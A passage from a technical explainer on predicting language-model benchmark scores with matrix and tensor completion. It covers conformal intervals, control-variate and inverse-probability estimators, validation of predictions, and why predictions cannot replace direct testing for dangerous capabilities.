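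The inputs also differed, since Zhang and colleagues gave each method they tested 50 items from the benchmark it was predicting, while BenchPress had none. A prediction with an error of about 6 points is useful when no other result is available, but less useful when an evaluator could run 50 random items and expect an error of about 5 points, however strong the model is.

Before using a grid to predict a new model's results, an evaluator can check whether the model falls within the grid's range by running it on a random sample of items from a benchmark that many earlier models have taken. If the new model's average is well inside the range of the earlier models' scores, their results can make the estimate more precise. If it is near or above the highest of those scores, it is safer to use the budget for random items from each benchmark of interest and rely on the model's average on those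 items, perhaps with the augmented estimator's adjustment.

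## Checking a prediction and stating its uncertainty

An evaluator may want to predict the outcome of a single run, a cell's pass probability, or a model's average over a benchmark. Each needs its own kind of interval. Even if the evaluator knows that a model's pass probability on an item is exactly 0.7, a prediction for a single run must include both pass and fail to be right at least 90% of the time, which makes it uninformative.

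In practice, the evaluator also has to estimate the probability. If the fitted log-odds are 0.85 with a standard error of 0.3, the 90% interval for the pass probability runs from 59% to 79%. More data can narrow this interval.

Averages are easier to predict because luck on separate items mostly cancels. If the model attempts 1,000 such items once each, its score has about a 90% chance of falling between 67.6% and 72.4%. But errors in the estimated probabilities don't cancel if they are all in the same direction. For example, if every estimate is five points too high, the predicted average will also be five points too high.

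### Intervals built from past errors

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval by looking at how large a method's errors were on results it hadn't seen. Gui, Barber and Ma (2023), in *Conformalized matrix completion*, adapt it to tables with gaps. Their procedure works with any completion method:

1. Split the filled cells at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the completion method to the training set and predict the calibration cells.
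3. Record the size of each error. If some cells are harder to predict than others, divide each error by an estimate of that cell's uncertainty.
4. Find the value that 90% of these errors don't exceed, with a small allowance for the empty cell's own error.
5. Extend the interval by that amount on each side of the prediction for every empty cell, after multiplying by the cell's uncertainty if step 3 divided by it.

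With 99 calibration cells, a 90% interval uses the 90th smallest error. Adding the unknown error of an empty cell gives 100 errors. If the cells are exchangeable, any of the 100 was equally likely to be the one left empty, so the empty cell's error has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the low-rank model is wrong, but a poor model makes large errors on the calibration cells, which widens the intervals.

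In simulations with tables of rank eight, Gui and colleagues fitted models with ranks from two to 40, and their 90% conformal intervals had almost exactly 90% coverage at every rank. Intervals calculated from the low-rank model's own formulas often covered too little when the fitted rank was too high. On a table of daily sales at 1,115 drugstores, where some cells were more likely to be hidden than others, coverage of the model-based intervals fell to 75% at high ranks, while that of the conformal intervals stayed near 90%.

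Exchangeability fails when evaluators are more likely to run some cells than others. Gui and colleagues correct for this by weighting each calibration error by (1 − p)/p, where p is the cell's chance of being run. Suppose 100 cells have an 80% chance of being run and another 100 have a 20% chance. About 80 cells from the first group and 20 from the second are then filled, leaving 20 and 80 empty. The weights are 0.25 for the first group and 4 for the second, so the filled cells have total weights of 20 and 80, the same mix as the empty cells.

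Like Ma and Chen's weighting, this requires every cell to have some chance of being run and cells to be filled independently of one another. If the evaluator estimates these chances with Davenport and colleagues' one-bit method, the bound on the lost coverage shrinks only in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the smaller dimension. If that dimension is 100 models, the bound is about 0.32, ignoring constants, which would reduce a 90% guarantee to 58%. In simulations, the loss was much smaller, even when the noisiest cells were the least likely to be observed.

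Sun and Chen (2024), in *Conformalized Tensor Completion with Riemannian Optimization*, extend the method to tensors. They also relax the independence condition, which benchmark data violate, by letting a cell's chance of being observed depend on whether its neighbours were observed. They test the method on maps of electrons in the upper atmosphere over the United States and Canada, using a completed version of the maps as the truth and hiding the cells that real instruments had missed.

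| Treatment of missing cells | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 46% | 52% |
| A separate chance for each cell | 65% | 77% |
| Chances that also depend on neighbours | 90% | 94% |

The evaluator would have to decide which cells count as neighbours, which is clear on a map but not in a benchmark grid. One option might be to treat all the cells that one release post could have filled as neighbours.

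In *Conformal Prediction for Dyadic Regression Under Complex Missingness*, Lunde, Yang and colleagues (2026) cover some data that are missing not at random, where hidden traits of a cell's row and column may affect both its value and its chance of being observed. Their weighted intervals approach the intended coverage as the table grows, even for cells the user picks because their predicted values are high. But the theory assumes that the rows and columns list the same objects, such as people in a network, and that not too many cells are missing. It also assumes that relabelling the objects doesn't change the probabilities, which is doubtful if the evaluator singles out a model because it is the newest.

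Gui and colleagues guarantee coverage only on average over all empty cells, so intervals with 90% coverage overall can still be mostly wrong for a particular model. The guarantee also doesn't cover several intervals all being right at once. If ten 90% intervals were independent, all ten would contain the true values only about 35% of the time. *Structured Conformal Inference for Matrix Completion with Applications to Group Recommender Systems* (2024) addresses the harder problem of constructing intervals that hold jointly for a group of cells.

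Conformal intervals cover the result an evaluator would record, not the underlying pass probability. For a pass/fail cell, the interval becomes a set containing "pass", "fail" or both. It will often contain both when probabilities are near 0.7, so the method is more useful for benchmark scores than for single outcomes.

### How wide BenchPress's intervals are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculate conformal intervals for BenchPress's predicted benchmark scores. They train a small neural network to estimate how large the error in each cell is likely to be, and call this estimate the cell's risk score. The network uses the disagreement between BenchPress and other prediction methods, the number of known scores for the model and the benchmark, and how closely other models and benchmarks resemble them. To set the interval for a hidden cell, they divide the error in each of the other hidden cells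 by that cell's risk score, take the 90th percentile of the results, and multiply it by the risk score of the cell being predicted.

The 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, so the interval for a predicted score of 60% typically runs from 46.5% to 73.5%. The predictions are much less precise than BenchPress's median error of 4.6 points suggests.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured the coverage of 80% intervals in a separate test on 23 benchmarks, each with scores for at least 30 models. The intervals contained between 79.8% and 80.0% of the hidden scores. Their median width was 32 points when five scores on the benchmark were visible and 23 points when 20 were. These benchmarks were among those with the most scores, and coverage could be worse for scores that nobody has published.

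BenchPress also turns the risk score into a trust probability, the chance that the true score is within a chosen number of points of the prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos group hidden cells with similar risk scores, count how many predictions in each group were within that distance, and adjust the results so that trust never rises as risk increases. Predictions with lower risk scores tended to be more accurate. The median error was 1.83 points for the 20% of predictions with the lowest risk and 3.10 points for the lowest 60%.

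### Using predictions to sharpen fresh measurements

If the evaluator can run some items on the new model, the predictions don't have to stand in for results. Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, use matrix completion only to correct for luck in which items the evaluator ran. They estimate a model's average as

estimate = average result on items run − λ · (average prediction on items run − average prediction on all items)

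The part in brackets is a control variate, a quantity that is zero on average but tends to rise and fall with the error in the sample. The multiplier λ sets the size of the correction.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the evaluator runs a new model on 100 of them, chosen at random. The model passes 62. The completed grid predicts an average pass rate of 66% on those 100 items and 60% on all 1,000, which suggests that the sample was easier than the full benchmark. With λ = 1, the estimate is 62% − (66% − 60%) = 56%.

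Suppose an error in the low-rank model raises every prediction by ten points. The two average predictions become 76% and 70%, but they still differ by six points, so the estimate is still 56%. If the evaluator had instead filled the 900 empty cells with predictions and averaged all 1,000 cells, the error would have raised the estimate from 59.6% to 68.6%.

Irregular errors don't cause bias either. For any fixed list of predictions, the sample average equals the average over all items when averaged over every random sample the evaluator could have drawn. The bracket is therefore zero on average. Since the average result on randomly chosen items is already unbiased, the estimate stays unbiased even when the predictions are bad, though it can be less precise.

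This protection requires some randomly chosen runs of the target model. If a developer supplies results on 100 items because the model did unusually well on them, the predictions can't remove that advantage unless they were also unusually high for those items. If nobody has run the target model, there are no results to compare with the predictions.

The predictions also must not use the results they help to correct. Fisch and colleagues split the items into ten groups. For each group, they hide all the target models' results and predict them from the rest of the grid. Their confidence intervals are valid for large samples as long as the predictions converge as data accumulate, whether or not the grid has low rank.

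They also choose λ from the data. The best value for a single model's average is the covariance between predictions and results divided by the variance of the predictions. If the predictions are useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the plain average. With the best λ, their formula implies that

variance = variance of the plain average · (1 − (1 − p)ρ²)

where p is the share of items run and ρ is the correlation between predictions and results. In the example above, p is 0.1. If ρ is 0.6, the 90% interval shrinks from about 8.0 points on each side to 6.6.

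The randomness of single runs limits this gain. If half the items have a pass probability of 30% and the other half 70%, even predictions that match every probability exactly have a correlation of only 0.4 with the results. The interval then narrows by only about 7%.

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, including MMLU and the software-repair test SWE-bench. The intervals' coverage was close to the intended 90%. When the evaluator ran only a small share of the items, the intervals were on average over 20% narrower than those from the plain average, and over 30% narrower on one question-answering dataset. CollabEval needed about 45% of the items to be as precise as the plain average was with 60%. Filling the gaps with uncorrected predictions didn't give valid intervals and sometimes increased the error.

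When Fisch and colleagues used only the weakest earlier models, precision improved less, but the intervals still had valid coverage. So predictions for a stronger model can fail, as they did in the extrapolation tests, without making this kind of estimate misleading.

### Unequal chances of running an item

An evaluator may want to run some items more often than others, perhaps because the predictions for them are poor. Augmented inverse-probability weighting allows this if the evaluator records each item's chance of selection, π:

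estimate = average over all items of [ prediction + (run/π) · (result − prediction) ]

Here "run" is 1 if the evaluator ran the item and 0 otherwise. Over repeated random selections, run/π averages 1, so the two prediction terms cancel on average and leave the true result. The augmented estimator that worked best for stronger models in Zhang and colleagues' tests is of this type.

For example, suppose a benchmark has 100 coding items and 900 others, and the average prediction is 60%. The evaluator runs each coding item with a 50% chance and each other item with a 10% chance, which gives 50 coding results and 90 others. The results average ten points below the predictions on coding and two points above them elsewhere. Coding makes up a tenth of the benchmark, so its correction is −1.0 points. The other items make up nine tenths, so their correction is +1.8 points, and the corrected estimate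 is 60.8%. Averaging all 140 differences equally would give 57.7%, because coding items are over-represented in the sample.

For published results, the evaluator has to estimate the selection chances, so the evaluation is reliable only if either those estimates or the predictions are right.

### Intervals that rely on low rank

Control variates need many items to average over, so an interval for the pass probability in a single cell has to rely more heavily on the low-rank model, unless the evaluator can run that cell many times. Measuring a probability of 0.7 to within five percentage points with 90% confidence takes about 230 runs.

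*Uncertainty quantification for nonconvex tensor completion* (2020) finds the approximate distribution of the fitted values. Sun and Chen note that such work typically assumes cells are missing uniformly at random, but benchmark data don't meet this assumption.

In *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) develop intervals for uneven data from sites such as Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Each model has a latent score for each type of task, and possibly for each language or group of users. These scores form a low-rank tensor. The log-odds that model A beats model B are the difference between their scores.

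A vote therefore gives information only about the difference between two entries, while a pass or fail depends on a single entry. Scores of 1 and 0 give the same 73% chance of winning as scores of 5 and 4. If these scores were log-odds of passing an item, the first pair would mean pass probabilities of 73% and 50%, and the second 99.3% and 98.2%. We can't tell these cases apart from votes, so Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun require the models' scores to add up to zero within each type of task.

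The semiparametric approach gives an interval for one quantity, such as the gap between two models on coding, and accounts for the rest of the tensor without reporting it. After fitting the tensor, it corrects the estimate using a weighted average of the differences between each vote and its predicted probability. The weights are chosen so that small errors in the fitted tensor have almost no effect on the corrected estimate, which is then approximately normal in large samples.

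Lopsided contests make the correction unstable. The information in a vote is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first model wins, so a contest with a 95% favourite provides about a fifth as much information as an even one. The method therefore divides each difference by the information in that contest, a step called score whitening, and weights each contest by the inverse of its chance of occurring. The theory also extends to one-bit tensor completion, which applies to pass/fail grids. Unlike CollabEval's intervals, the intervals from this theory depend on the latent tensor having low rank.

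### Testing predictions before using them

Whatever method an evaluator uses, a test is informative only if the hidden cells resemble the cells that need predicting:

1. Decide which empty cells matter and hide known results in the same pattern. For a benchmark that a model has never taken, hide all the model's results on it. For a new developer's model, leave out one family at a time.
2. Choose the rank, fit the model and calculate the intervals without using the hidden results.
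3. Predict the same cells from the model's average, the item's average, and the two combined in log-odds.
4. Compare the average log loss of all these predictions, and check whether the probabilities are calibrated.
5. Examine the worst errors and see which models, items or prompt settings they share.
6. Run a random sample of cells that are really empty, and repeat the checks on the results.

Predictions are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cells with a predicted pass probability of 70% are passes. Among 1,000 such cells, if they are independent, the number of passes should usually be within about 30 of 700. If only 640 pass, the predictions are too optimistic. Calibration alone isn't enough, because predicting 60% for every cell is perfectly calibrated if 60% of the cells are passes. The log loss is lower when correct predictions are more confident, so comparing the log loss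 of the low-rank fit with that of the simple averages shows whether the fit improves on them.

The evaluator should check calibration and coverage separately for new models, sparsely tested items and each prompt setting. If 90% intervals cover 95% of the results for 900 ordinary cells but only 45% for 100 cells from new models, overall coverage is still 90%. The evaluator should interpret results from small groups cautiously, because with 20 independent cells and a true coverage of 90%, measured coverage has a standard error of nearly seven percentage points.

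A report on predicted benchmark scores should give the 95th percentile error and the largest errors along with the median. If a few large errors all involve tool use, for instance, they suggest a missing factor, while errors scattered over small benchmarks may be noise.

### Choosing what to run next

Which cells to run next depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. For a benchmark average, choosing items at random keeps the estimate unbiased. To compare two new models, it is better to give both the same items, since Fisch and colleagues got the narrowest intervals for differences this way.

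BenchPress's risk scores show which predictions in a completed score table most need replacing with real results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also searched for the ten benchmarks that would best preserve the ranking of models. Knowing the scores on these ten put 88.9% of model pairs in the right order, counting only pairs whose true scores differed by at least five points. The figure was 86.2% when the search included only cheap benchmarks. They chose and tested both sets on the same table, as they did with the best five benchmarks.

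Bowyer and colleagues select items within a benchmark one at a time, each time adding the item with the highest ratio of information about the total score to overlap with the items already chosen. This tends to select items of medium difficulty. They advise against using such a set for models much stronger or weaker than the earlier models, because those models may pass or fail every item.

An evaluator can select items at random, giving the most informative items a higher chance of selection and every item at least a 5% chance. Weighting each result by the inverse of its selection probability corrects for the unequal chances, and the 5% minimum keeps every weight at or below 20.

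### Matching the prediction to the decision

Some decisions can tolerate errors in individual cells. A developer comparing many training checkpoints can use predictions to drop the weakest and run the full benchmarks on the rest. An evaluator can use predictions to decide which benchmarks to run first. In both cases, later runs can correct many of the mistakes, so predictions that are usually close are useful even if some are far off.

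Ruling out a dangerous capability may depend on a single cell. Even if 90% intervals had exactly the intended coverage, about 13 of a model's 133 benchmark scores would fall outside them on average, and the score on a hacking test could be among them. This is more likely if the developer strengthened or removed hacking skill separately from other skills.

Running the model on the task directly gives a clearer limit on its pass probability. If it fails all of 30 independent runs, the 95% upper limit is 9.5%. Bringing the limit below 1% takes 299 runs without a pass. Even a 1% chance may be too high, since someone who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. These limits apply only to the prompt settings the evaluator tested.

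Predictions can still help an evaluator decide which dangerous tasks to test first. A high predicted pass probability is a good reason to test a task early and with the strongest available harness, but a low one doesn't justify skipping the test.
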